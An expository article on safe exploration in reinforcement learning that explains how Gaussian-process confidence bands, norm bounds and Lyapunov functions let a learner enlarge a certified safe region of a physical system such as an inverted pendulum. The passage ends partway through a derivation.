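# Safe exploration that starts from a certified region and enlarges it as a dynamics model is learned

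## The problem of exploring without leaving safety

Safe exploration is the problem of learning to control a physical system by experimenting on it without causing a failure. It belongs partly to control engineering and partly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by acting and observing the results. Most reinforcement learning methods explore by adding randomness to their actions, so that they eventually try everything. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a robot or a gas turbine, some of those actions break the machine.

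Avoiding this creates a circular problem. The learner needs data from unfamiliar states to establish whether they are safe, but it may enter only states already proven safe. To start, an engineer supplies a small region where the system is provably safe. Data from inside that region improve a model of how the system moves, and the better model extends the proof to a slightly larger region.

The inverted pendulum is the usual small example, and Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, tested their method on it. A rod stands upright on a motorised hinge, and the motor has to keep it from falling. Write ψ for the angle from upright, m for the mass, W for the weight, l for the length, λ for friction and u for the motor's torque. The rod then obeys

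ml²ψ̈ = Wl sin ψ − λψ̇ + u.

Gravity's torque on the rod, Wl sin ψ, grows as the rod leans, but the control torque is limited. Suppose its maximum is half of Wl. It can then hold a rod at rest up to 30°, where sin ψ is one half. Beyond that angle, even full torque cannot lift the rod, and it falls whatever the program does. A rod already swinging outwards becomes unrecoverable at a smaller angle, perhaps 20°, before anything looks wrong.

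Now suppose the engineer's equations underestimate the rod's weight by a fifth. The calculated tipping point is then about 39°, and a program that relied on it might let the rod lean to 35° and be unable to bring it back. The program can't safely find the true tipping point by letting the rod lean past it, because the rod would fall. But the rod's acceleration at 5° and 10° already reveals a good deal about its weight, which is why exploring from inside the safe region can work.

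### States, policies and certified sets

The state x is everything needed to predict what the system does next: for the pendulum, its angle and angular velocity. The action u is what the controller can choose, here the torque. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every state. A dynamics model is a function, partly or wholly learned from data, that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Berkenkamp and colleagues write the true dynamics as

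f(x,u) = h(x,u) + g(x,u),

where h is the part known in advance and g is the error that remains to be learned. For their pendulum they took as h a linearised textbook model with too low a mass and no friction, so g had to make up the difference.

A constraint is a limit that the state or action must respect, such as "the angle stays below 45°". A state can respect the constraint now and still be unsafe, like the rod swinging outwards at 20°. Proofs therefore use invariant sets, which the system never leaves once inside, under a given policy. If an invariant set lies entirely within the constraints, a system that starts there and follows that policy will always respect them. A region of attraction is an invariant set from which the system also converges to a target state, here upright and at rest. Berkenkamp (2019) notes in the doctoral thesis *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that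 convergence and constraint satisfaction do not imply each other. A pendulum could swing forever within its limits without settling, or settle only after hitting the wall.

A certified safe set is a set of states from which a known policy, called the backup policy, provably keeps the system within its constraints, usually with a stated probability. States outside the set may also be safe, but the proof does not yet cover them. Each set is specific to its policy, because a strong controller can recover a rod that a weaker one would drop. The safe seed is the small certified set, with its policy, that someone must supply before learning starts.

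### A model with error bars

To extend a proof beyond the seed, the learner needs an estimate of how wrong its model might be at each point. Most of the work described here uses a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model of an unknown function that returns a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. After n measurements, the prediction is μ_n and the uncertainty, a standard deviation, is σ_n. The engineer's main choice is the kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Under many common kernels, the function has similar values at nearby inputs and unrelated values at distant ones.

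On a graph of the model error g against the rod's angle, the GP's prediction before any data is a flat line at zero inside a band of constant width. After measurements at 0°, 5° and 10°, the line bends towards the three points. The band becomes very narrow at each point, though sensor noise keeps it from closing, and widens a little in between. It is still fairly narrow at 12°, but by 30° it is about as wide as it was at the start, because the measurements give almost no information about the error there. An engineer can make measurements informative over a wider range by building more structure into the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues combined a local kernel like this one with a linear kernel, so that a slope measured near upright gives some information about larger angles.

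The methods assume that the true dynamics lie within β_n σ_n of the prediction, a distance called the confidence half-width. Choosing β_n so that this assumption holds is a separate problem. Any dynamics that stay within this distance of the prediction everywhere are plausible, and a proof of safety has to cover all of them.

### Certify, measure, update

Most of these methods are variations on one loop. In the version of Berkenkamp and colleagues it goes roughly like this:

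1. With the present model, find a policy π_n and the largest set that π_n provably never leaves, whichever plausible dynamics is the true one. The proof can come from a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that must fall at every step.
2. Collect the state-action pairs (x,u) that start in this set and whose next state also lies in it, again under every plausible dynamics. Pick the pair about which the model is most uncertain.
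3. Drive the system to x, apply u and record where it lands. If the trip comes too near the edge of the set, π_n takes over.
4. Add the measurement to the GP and go back to step 1.

The second step allows actions that π_n would never take. Suppose the pendulum is certified out to 10° and is leaning at 8°. π_n would push it back towards upright, but a trial may push it slightly outwards, provided the rod is certain to land within the certified set, from which π_n can return it to upright. Such trials near the edge narrow the uncertainty band just beyond it, so some of those outer states pass the test in step 1 on the next round.

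The new certified set can be smaller than the old one, since a policy tuned for better performance may be certified over a smaller region. This does no harm, because the earlier policy is still certified and the learner can go back to it.

### What the loop needs before it can start

If nothing is known about the system, the first action may be fatal. Berkenkamp therefore treats a safe starting point as the minimal assumption for safe learning. Such a starting point is often easy to provide. Most physical models are accurate near the usual operating point and less accurate farther away, so a controller designed using only the model h will normally hold the pendulum within a few degrees of upright. A car can start by standing still or driving slowly along the middle of its lane.

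Some schemes come close to assuming the problem is already solved, as Berkenkamp says, because they require a backup policy that works from every state or a human ready to step in. Starting from a seed assumes much less. The seed covers a small part of the state space, may perform terribly, and yields data only from that part. Learning from there is in one respect harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the system may have to learn how to recover from a promising fast trajectory before it can try one, and that knowledge may not improve its performance on the task.

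The other requirement is some regularity in the dynamics, usually a Lipschitz constant L, which means that if two inputs lie a distance d apart, their outputs differ by at most L·d. Suppose one observation shows that, from a given state, the backup policy leads to a next state inside the certified set with 0.05 to spare. If L is 2, that observation also certifies every state within 0.025 of that state, because their next states must fall inside the set too.

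For a discontinuous system there is no such L. Even a thousand harmless measurements cannot rule out a state between them that makes the rod fall. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that a minute change to the policy can also change the behaviour completely, so even trying to improve a working controller would be risky. Choosing the measurements more cautiously would not help, because we would have no reason to infer anything about one state from data at another.

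GP methods usually assume a known bound on the complexity of g under the chosen kernel, which is a stronger assumption than a Lipschitz constant. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) achieves much more with the loop than the 2017 work did, but it still starts inside an invariant safe set and assumes Lipschitz dynamics and a known complexity bound.

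### Safe when, and how often

Papers on "safe reinforcement learning" make promises of very different strength under that one name.

The methods described here aim to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system never violates a constraint during learning, from the first trial onwards. Berkenkamp and colleagues study a system whose measurements are random but whose motion is not. For them, 1 − δ is the probability that the band contains the true dynamics at all states and actions and after every update. The theorem rules out any failure if the band does contain them, and guarantees nothing otherwise. So δ applies to the whole run and is not a failure rate per step that adds up as the robot keeps running.

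Much of the literature instead uses safety in expectation over an episode. Each state and action has a cost, and the policy must keep the expected total below a threshold ξ. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is one of the most popular formulations, partly because the constraint has the same mathematical form as the reward, and well-known algorithms such as constrained policy optimization build on it. However, it permits failures. If a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, costs are not discounted, and ξ = 0.05, then a policy that drops the pendulum in one episode out of twenty satisfies the constraint, even though it drops it about fifty times in a thousand episodes. A guarantee at every step with δ = 0.05 means at least a 95% chance of no fall in the whole thousand. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: A Generalized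 Formulation and Algorithms* (2023) covers intermediate forms, including one in which the total cost must stay under the threshold in every episode and one that limits the cost at each step.

An even weaker guarantee covers only the final policy. A common technique turns the constraint into a penalty, subtracts it from the reward and adjusts its weight until the policy complies. Until then, violations reduce the reward but are not prevented. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a method of this type and acknowledges that safety holds when the algorithm converges, not while it learns. Prajapat and colleagues judge that methods with constraints in expectation also typically guarantee safety only for the final policy. This may be enough for a policy trained in a simulator and deployed afterwards, but not for one that has to be trained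 on the real system.

### With and without resets

In episodic learning, the system returns to the same initial state after a fixed number of steps, because a simulator restarts or a technician sets the rod upright. Each trial then begins from a state known to be safe, and the learner never has to return there on its own. The trials themselves can still be unsafe, because they can cause damage that a reset does not repair, such as a bent rod.

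Non-episodic learning has no resets. All the data come from one continuous trajectory, as with a drone in flight, so an early mistake limits everything after it. A state can therefore be undesirable even if it isn't dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift, because the valley is harmless but the skier couldn't get back up to keep skiing. The lack of resets also makes step 3 of the loop harder in practice. The 2017 analysis assumes that the system can reach any state in the certified set, but a system on a single trajectory has to steer to the state it has chosen to measure, using the same imperfect model that the measurement is meant to improve.

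Prajapat and colleagues prove that a system can learn its dynamics to a chosen tolerance, limited by the noise, in finite time and without resets, while staying safe throughout with high probability. They demonstrate the approach on simulated car racing and drone flight. Each plan must always allow a return to the safe set, though the system need not go back. The system still cannot reach safe behaviour if the only way there is through unsafe behaviour.

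### Where the approach came from

The backup policy goes back at least to *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, who worked on gas turbines at Siemens. A turbine run at high output develops a "humming" in its combustion chamber that can damage it. In their simplified simulation, each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above one half, and fuel can drop by only 0.05 per step. In many states that look safe, damage is therefore already unavoidable, as with the outward-swinging rod. Hans and colleagues call these states supercritical. Their learner estimated the worst reward that would follow an action if the backup policy then took over, avoided actions where the estimate was too low, and explored outwards level by level from a safe start. It caused no damage in two experiments. It explored less of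 the space with a backup policy learned from a 324-step demonstration than with a hand-written one, because the poorer policy made more actions look unsafe. In all the later work, too, how much a learner can explore depends on how good its way back to safety is.

What the turbine method lacked was an account of its own uncertainty. Moldovan and Abbeel made this criticism of it in 2012, and they put the way back into the definition of safety. They worked with finite Markov decision processes, models with a finite list of states in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, here partly unknown. A policy is safe in their sense if, whenever someone recalls the system, a return policy brings it home with at least a set probability. (They write δ for this probability of success; later papers use δ for the probability of failure.)

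Two of their small counterexamples explain the design of later methods. In one, two models are equally likely, and the way home is "up" in the first and "left" in the second. A return route exists in either case, but the learner cannot tell which it is, so going out is unsafe. A single backup policy has to work across the plausible models. In the other, averaging two equally likely models makes an unsafe policy look safe, which rules out planning on the best estimate alone. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general procedure is expected. They instead used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly but that permits less exploration, and tested it on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, with Martian terrain among the test problems.

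From 2014, researchers applied the idea to continuous systems with learned models. *Reachability-based safe learning with Gaussian processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) learned a system's unknown dynamics with a GP and used them to recompute the largest safe set step by step, on a simulated cart-pole and a real quadrotor. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) also used a GP, in finite problems. It had a simulated rover map unknown terrain outwards from points known to be safe, using a technique from work on tuning parameters safely. The 2017 pendulum study then combined these ideas for continuous states and actions, with one policy that improved during learning and also served as the backup.

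## How far a learned model can be trusted

Every certificate in the loop depends on one statement about the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all states x, all actions u and all numbers of measurements n at once,

|g(x,u) − μ_n(x,u)| ≤ β_n σ_n(x,u).

Here μ_n predicts the model error g, so h + μ_n predicts the next state, and the true dynamics f lie within the same distance of that prediction. Berkenkamp and colleagues call a model with this property well calibrated. Their safety proof applies to any such model, so an ensemble of neural networks could replace the GP if someone showed that it was well calibrated. For GPs, theorems give a suitable β_n.

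It is demanding to require that the model's uncertainty band contain the true dynamics at every certified state at once. A certificate for the pendulum covers thousands of states, and the rod may fall from a single state where the true dynamics lie outside the band.

### From measurements to a band

Write z = (x,u) for a state and action together. After each trial the learner records y, the observed next state minus what h predicted. From n such records, the GP computes

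μ_n(z) = k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ²I)⁻¹ y_n

σ_n²(z) = k(z,z) − k_n(z)ᵀ (K_n + σ²I)⁻¹ k_n(z).

σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, while σ_n is the model's uncertainty. The vector k_n(z) holds the kernel's value between z and each measured input, which shows how relevant each measurement is to z. The matrix K_n holds the kernel's values among the measured inputs. Its inverse prevents ten measurements at nearly the same angle from counting as ten separate pieces of evidence. Adding σ² along the diagonal (I is the identity matrix) keeps the prediction from following the noise exactly. In the second formula, k(z,z) is the variance before any data, and the rest is the amount by which the measurements reduce it.

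For example, suppose the noise level is σ = 1 and the kernel gives g a standard deviation of 10 before any data. The learner then takes one measurement and finds an error of 5. At that input, the prediction becomes 4.95 and the standard deviation drops to about 1. At an input whose correlation with the first is 0.8, the prediction is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 6.1. Where the correlation is only 0.1, the standard deviation is still 9.95.

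The measured values y_n appear in the first formula but not in the second. If the learner had measured 50, five standard deviations from the prior mean, the band would have narrowed by the same amount. So if the kernel does not suit the system, surprising data will not widen the band unless somebody changes the kernel.

### What β_n consists of

Berkenkamp and colleagues use

β_n = B + 4σ√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

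which they take from a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan. The same formula appears in the work of Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, which plans several steps ahead.

B is the RKHS norm bound. Each kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions formed by adding weighted copies of the kernel centred at different inputs: g(z) = Σ α_i k(z_i, z). The squared norm of such a function is Σ Σ α_i α_j k(z_i, z_j). The norm is large for functions that change sharply between inputs that the kernel treats as similar. For two inputs with correlation 0.8 in the example above, a function equal to 10 at both has a norm of at least 1.05, while one equal to 10 at the first and −10 at the second has a norm of at least 3.2.

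Without noise, the norm is all that β_n has to contain, and the proof is short. The prediction at z is then a weighted sum of measured values, Σ w_i g(z_i). Every function in the space also satisfies g(z) = ⟨g, k(z,·)⟩, the inner product of g with the kernel centred at z. Subtracting one from the other gives the prediction error as

g(z) − μ_n(z) = ⟨g, k(z,·) − Σ w_i k(z_i,·)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two norms. The norm of the right-hand factor is σ_n(z), so the error is at most B σ_n(z) at every input, with certainty.

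Noise adds an error to each measurement, and the weights carry these errors into the prediction. The second part of β_n bounds their combined effect, assuming the noise is σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Noise confined between −σ and σ meets this condition.

The bound must hold everywhere and after every update, so it includes the information capacity γ_n. The more separate things n measurements can reveal about g, the more separate ways noise can cause errors in the model. Formally, γ_n is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + σ⁻²K) over all choices of n inputs. In the example, a measurement at an input unrelated to all earlier ones adds about 2.3 to this quantity, and a second measurement at the same input adds only 0.34. For many common kernels, γ_n therefore grows more slowly than n, which later matters for how many trials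 exploration takes. Computing γ_n exactly is NP-hard in general, as Koller and colleagues note, but a greedy procedure approximates it with a known error. If the state has q components, each trial yields q measurements, all of which count toward n.

The failure probability δ has little effect on β_n because it enters through a logarithm under a square root. With B = 2, σ = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ_n = 20, which is roughly the information in nine unrelated measurements, β_n is 21.6. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0005, raises β_n only to 23.4.

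But 21.6 is already a very large multiplier. Even where the data have reduced σ_n from 10 to 0.5, the confidence half-width is 10.8, which is more than the standard deviation before any measurements. A learner with a band this wide would certify hardly anything beyond its seed.

### A tighter form, computed from the data

Part of this width comes from loose constants. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the available bounds and gives Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem with a factor of √2 where the 2017 paper has 4. That change alone reduces β_n in the example to 8.9. The review also notes that the theorem requires the noise variance entered in the GP to be at least 1. The example meets this condition because the noise is the unit of measurement. An engineer who enters a much smaller variance in the GP, and the same small σ in front of the root,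 gets a β_n that the theorem does not support.

The rest of the slack comes from γ_n, which describes the most informative measurements anyone could have taken. Prajapat and colleagues use a bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis that replaces it with the measurements actually taken:

β_n = B + √(ln det(I + σ⁻²K_n) + 2 ln(n_x/δ)).

They write √β_n for this quantity. Half the logarithm of the determinant is the information in the data so far, and a computer can evaluate it directly. The number of state components n_x appears because each component gets its own GP and an equal share of δ. If the measurements in the example contain half of the maximum information, β_n for a single component is 7.1. The noise level no longer multiplies the root, because σ⁻² inside the determinant already accounts for it. According to Fiedler and colleagues, machine learning researchers have rarely used this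 result, although it was published more than a decade ago.

Both theorems allow each input to depend on everything that happened before, which is necessary because the learner chooses its next measurement after seeing the last. This also makes them applicable to a system without resets. They require the noise to be sub-Gaussian given the whole history. Prajapat and colleagues assume that a disturbance acting on the motion itself meets this condition, and that the learner observes the state. A steady crosswind missing from the drone's state description would violate the condition because it pushes the same way at every step. The GP would fit the wind's effect as part of g and give a narrow band around a prediction that becomes wrong when the wind drops.

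### Why a certificate does not lapse

β_n grows as data accumulate, so the band can widen at inputs where new measurements barely reduce σ_n. If β_n rises from 7.0 to 7.5 while σ_n stays at 6.0, the half-width increases from 42 to 45. The prediction μ_n also changes with every update. A state that barely passed the safety test could therefore fail it a few trials later, even though the system has not changed.

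At each state-action pair, Berkenkamp and colleagues compute an interval Q_n for the value of the Lyapunov function at the next state, and keep only its overlap with the previous intervals: C_n = C_{n−1} ∩ Q_n. The guarantee covers all n at once, so with probability 1 − δ the true value lies in every interval and therefore in their overlap, with no extra failure probability. Neither end of C_n can move outward, so a pair that has passed the safety test once continues to pass it after later updates. Prajapat and colleagues apply the same method to whole functions, keeping only the dynamics functions that fit inside the confidence band of every update so far.

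The drawback is that if an early interval misses the true value, every later overlap will miss it too. This may occasionally be detectable, because an empty overlap would prove that at least one interval was wrong, but an error that leaves the overlap non-empty can't be detected this way.

### Two readings of the probability

In all these bounds, g is a fixed function and only the noise is random. The probability 1 − δ is therefore frequentist. If the same robot repeated its learning run many times with fresh noise, then in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the runs the band would contain g at every point and at all times. This holds for every g whose norm is at most B.

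A Bayesian guarantee treats g itself as random. The engineer assumes that the dynamics are a draw from the GP prior, and the probability describes the uncertainty about that draw that remains after seeing the data. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to choose β for safe sets found by reachability analysis. Its measurements have no noise, so nothing would be random under the frequentist reading. The guarantee is still probabilistic because, under the Bayesian assumption, many different dynamics could have produced the same data. If one drew many systems from the prior and computed a safe set for each, at least the stated share of the sets would be correct.

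The Bayesian reading doesn't require the norm bound B, but it does require a prior that describes the distribution the system was drawn from, which is hard to make sense of when there is only one robot. Neither assumption is a special case of the other. Under the usual smooth kernels, a function drawn from the GP prior has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, because the draws are rougher than any function in the space. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They compute the band with the GP's formulas but assume the function has bounded norm, and rely on the theorem to make the band wide enough.

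### Setting β to 2

Neither reading supports the values of β_n used in the founding experiments. For the pendulum, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the theoretical β_n with 2, because the theoretical band was too conservative for efficient learning. They acknowledge that the safety condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states jointly. Koller and colleagues did the same. Fiedler and colleagues list other researchers who chose 3 or 4.

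Intervals that are likely to contain g at each input separately are much less likely to contain it at all inputs at once. Under the Bayesian reading, an interval extending two standard deviations either side of the mean contains g with about 95% probability at any one input. On a grid of 1,000 states, g would fall outside its interval at 46 states on average, usually in clusters because errors at neighbouring states are correlated. In one simulated system that Oh and colleagues drew from the GP's own prior, β had to be about 4.3 for a 50% chance that the intervals held across a whole grid of states and actions, and 5.3 for a 99% chance.

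Koller and colleagues also define safety over the whole run rather than at each step. Their theorem guarantees this safety when β is valid, but their experiments do not use a valid β.

Fiedler and colleagues measured the consequences for SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that tunes a controller's settings and tries only those whose performance, according to a GP, stays above a safety threshold. The unknown function in SafeOpt maps settings to performance instead of states to next states, but the algorithm uses the same band, and the 2017 proof for dynamics largely follows SafeOpt's proof. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that had used a valid β_n.

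They first tested the band alone. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. The GP had the correct kernel. With β = 2, the function left the band at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the same β was nearly always adequate for some functions but failed most of the time for others.

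A function can leave the band somewhere without causing an accident, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, starting from random safe points. The algorithm tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with β = 2, and in none with Abbasi-Yadkori's bound, the true norm and δ = 0.01.

These percentages come from one synthetic function with a threshold close to its average value, and they would be different for a pendulum. The pendulum simulated in 2017 never fell. Still, the synthetic experiment refutes the idea that two standard deviations are a harmless approximation to the theorem. An engineer could find a better constant by trial and error, but on a real machine the errors would be the accidents that the method is supposed to prevent.

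### The norm bound is a guess

Even the correct formula can fail if B, the norm bound it contains, is too low. In another 10,000 runs, Fiedler and colleagues used the correct formula but set B too low, at 2.5. The algorithm tried unsafe settings in 1,338 of those runs, compared with the roughly 100 that δ = 0.01 would allow.

Fiedler and colleagues review the many mathematical expressions for the RKHS norm, looking for one that an engineer could use. For some kernels the norm is a kind of energy that penalises high frequencies, which helps intuition but gives no number. Other expressions yield numbers from the function's values at finitely many points, but these are only lower bounds. A narrow spike between any two measurements could make the norm arbitrarily large without changing the data. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications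 for control*, a summary for control engineers, that at present nobody can reliably derive a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

Choosing a very large B for safety doesn't work either, because the band becomes so wide that the learner cannot certify anything new and stops. People have little intuition for these norms, so it is unclear whether a value of 50 would be far too large or too small to be safe.

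The choice of kernel adds another difficulty, because g must lie in the kernel's space. Many kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but a function that can be approximated this way may still lie outside the space. With the common squared exponential kernel, the engineer chooses a length scale, the distance over which values remain correlated. A function in the space for a short length scale may lie outside the space for a longer one, and then no finite B exists. Engineers often refit the length scale as data arrive, which the theorems above do not cover. Fiedler and colleagues found existing theory on wrongly chosen kernels of little help, because the guarantees have the wrong form or the proposed algorithms may themselves try unsafe inputs.

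A small test by Oh and colleagues is more encouraging. They fitted three different kernels to 50 noise-free measurements of a system with randomly chosen polynomial dynamics, not drawn from the GP's prior. All the errors they checked stayed within β standard deviations. With two of the kernels, the largest error was about 3.3 standard deviations, against a β of 4.1 or 4.2. With the third, a Matérn kernel, the margin was narrower, at 4.30 against 4.44. But they tested only one system and checked only 10,000 of the hundred million state-action pairs on their grid.

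### Replacing B or estimating it

Fiedler and colleagues take the GP out of the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO, needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. As before, a result above the safety threshold also certifies nearby settings, but LoSBO first subtracts E to allow for noise. With a measured performance of 1.0, a threshold of 0.5, E = 0.1 and L = 2, every setting within 0.2 is safe. If L and E are correct, this is certain, with no failure probability δ. The GP only suggests which safe setting to try next, so β can be chosen freely without affecting safety, though a bad choice wastes trials.

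An engineer can often get L from physics or a detailed simulation, because it is a limit on a slope. Estimating it from trials on the real machine would be circular, since those trials already have to be safe. LoSBO has not been proven to explore everything it safely could, and its inventors suspect that there are cases where it doesn't, though they found none in their experiments. It also uses one global constant, which treats the whole space as if it were as steep as its steepest part, an objection Oh and colleagues raise against a related method.

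The other approach keeps the norm but estimates it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) introduced an algorithm that doesn't need to know the norm in advance, since a guess that is too high makes exploration over-cautious and one that is too low may make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) then proved safety for an algorithm of this kind. After every measurement, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far and computes their norms. It discards some of the largest norms, at most about 80 with the paper's settings, and uses the next largest as B. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can raise B but never lower it. With few data, the random functions vary widely and B is large, but it shrinks towards the true norm as measurements accumulate.

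Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions. It was too low for 2 of them, while their theorem allows about 20 such failures. On a function with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt failed to find the best setting in the time available when given a guess of 25, and it tried unsafe settings when given a guess of 1. Their algorithm found the best setting safely. It also improved controllers without a safety violation in six altered simulations, including a cart-pole and a four-legged "ant", and on a real rotary pendulum, where it tuned two controller parameters in 30 trials.

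Part of this success comes from estimating the norm locally, in small cubes around the data. Performance may change gradually among good controllers but abruptly at the edge of stability. For example, a system settles if it multiplies its state by 0.9999 at each step but diverges if the factor is 1.0001. The norm over a region that includes this edge is huge, and much of its size is irrelevant to a learner that stays on the stable side.

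However, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. It requires both a valid norm and a valid band, so their probabilities are multiplied. With the published settings this gives 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, and that figure itself holds with 99% confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions the algorithm generates. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this imposes a prior on the function and puts them essentially in the Bayesian setting. The 200 test functions were random sums of kernels, much like those the algorithm generates, so they provide little evidence of how the method would perform on a machine whose behaviour changes suddenly just beyond the data.

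Both replies concern controller tuning, where the unknown is a single performance value. With learned dynamics, the unknown is a vector of next-state errors, and Prajapat and colleagues assume a separate known bound B for each component of the state.

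## Enlarging a region of attraction with a Lyapunov function

A valid confidence band limits where the system can be one step from now, but a safety proof has to cover every later step too. Predicting those steps one after another doesn't work for long, because each prediction starts from the uncertain result of the one before, and the range of possible states can soon be wider than the constraints. A Lyapunov function removes the need for long chains of predictions. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If it decreases at every step taken from inside a suitable set, the system stays in that set and converges to the target, so the learner only has to check single steps, which it can do with the confidence band.

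### Why a one-step decrease is enough

The level set V(c) of the Lyapunov function v contains all states x with v(x) ≤ c. If v is a weighted sum of the squares of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the level sets are ellipses nested around the upright position, and a larger c gives a larger ellipse.

Suppose that a policy π moves the system from every state in V(c), except the target, to a state with a strictly lower v. A system that starts in V(c) then cannot leave it, because v starts at or below c and decreases at every step until the system reaches the target.

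The system also converges to the target if v and the dynamics are continuous and V(c) is closed and bounded. The values v(x_0), v(x_1), v(x_2), ... keep falling but cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit ℓ. If ℓ were positive, the system would remain forever in the shell where v is between ℓ and c, which does not contain the target. Under the conditions above, the drop in v per step has a positive minimum m on that shell, so v would fall below ℓ within (c − ℓ)/m + 1 steps, which is a contradiction. Therefore ℓ is zero, and the target is the only state where v is zero.

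The function v must decrease throughout the level set. The region where v decreases is typically irregular, and the largest level set that fits inside it leaves out parts of the region. From one of these parts, the system moves to a state with a lower v, but that state may lie outside the region, where v can rise again. The proof therefore covers only the level set. If the pendulum must also stay below 45°, c must be small enough to keep V(c) within that limit.

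An engineer has to supply v. For a mechanical system, the total energy is a natural candidate. Another is the cost-to-go, the total future cost of following a policy, which reinforcement learning algorithms compute anyway. If every state except the target has a positive cost and future costs are not discounted, the cost-to-go falls at each step by the cost of that step. The engineer can guess v without risking a false certificate, because a bad choice fails the decrease check and yields a small certified set.

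### Learning the region of a fixed policy

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, kept the policy fixed and learned only how far it could be trusted. They worked in continuous time, where h + g gives the velocity of the state instead of the next state. The Lyapunov function then changes at the rate

v̇(x) = ∂v/∂x · (h(x,π(x)) + g(x,π(x))),

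and the system is stable in a level set if this rate is negative throughout it. The rate is linear in g, so a GP for g immediately gives a GP for v̇. For a one-dimensional state, its standard deviation is |∂v/∂x| σ_n(x). At each state the learner adds the confidence half-width to the predicted rate and checks that the sum is still negative. Level sets are nested, so once some c fails, every larger c fails too, and a computer can find the largest certified level by binary search. The learner then measures the dynamics at the most uncertain state in the certified set, updates the GP and searches again.

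They tested the method on a simulated 150 g pendulum whose motor could not recover it from beyond 30°. The engineer's model was linear, ignored friction and had a mass of only 100 g. From this model they designed a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal feedback for linear systems, which also provides a quadratic Lyapunov function. Used without correction, the engineer's model gave a safe level set larger than the true one, including states from which the real pendulum would fall. The learner started from a seed of 5° and 10° per second, took 100 measurements, and certified a set that lay inside the true safe set.

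So data can correct a certificate that is too large, as well as enlarge one that is too small. But with a fixed policy, the certified set can never extend beyond the states that policy can stabilise. For example, a regulator designed for a pendulum a third lighter than the real one pushes too weakly, and measurements do not fix this unless they are used to update the policy.

### Bounding the next Lyapunov value

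SafeLyapunovLearning, the algorithm that Berkenkamp and colleagues published in 2017, updates the policy as well. It works in discrete time, where v is applied to the next state itself. A nonlinear function of a GP is no longer a GP, so they use a Lipschitz constant L_v of the Lyapunov function instead. If the next state lies within β_n σ_{n−1} of the prediction, its Lyapunov value lies within L_v β_n σ_{n−1} of the value at the prediction. After the latest update, the upper end of the interval is

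v(h(x,u) + μ_{n−1}(x,u)) + L_v β_n σ_{n−1}(x,u).

The learner keeps only the overlap of all intervals computed so far for a state-action pair, so its bound u_n(x,u) is the lowest upper end among them. For example, if the predicted next value is 0.50, the half-width is 0.04 and L_v is 2, the upper end is 0.50 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.58. Under that action, a state with v(x) = 0.60 passes the decrease test but a state with v(x) = 0.55 fails, even though the predicted next value is below v(x) in both cases.

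Certifying V(c) requires u_n(x,π(x)) < v(x) at every state x in V(c). There are infinitely many such states, and for a general GP no formula verifies the inequality for all of them at once. The learner therefore checks a finite grid and requires u_n to be below v by a margin at each grid point, to allow for the states in between.

The size of that margin follows from four Lipschitz constants. Let every state x lie within τ of some grid point x̂. The policy's actions at x and x̂ differ by at most L_π τ, so the two state-action pairs differ by at most (1 + L_π)τ. The next states then differ by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and their Lyapunov values by at most L_v L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The present values v(x) and v(x̂) differ by at most L_v τ. In the worst case these differences add up, so the change in v over one step differs between x and x̂ by at most L_Δv τ, where

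L_Δv = L_v L_f(L_π + 1) + L_v.

If v falls by more than L_Δv τ at the grid point, it still falls at x. The test at each grid point in V(c) is therefore

u_n(x,π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv τ,

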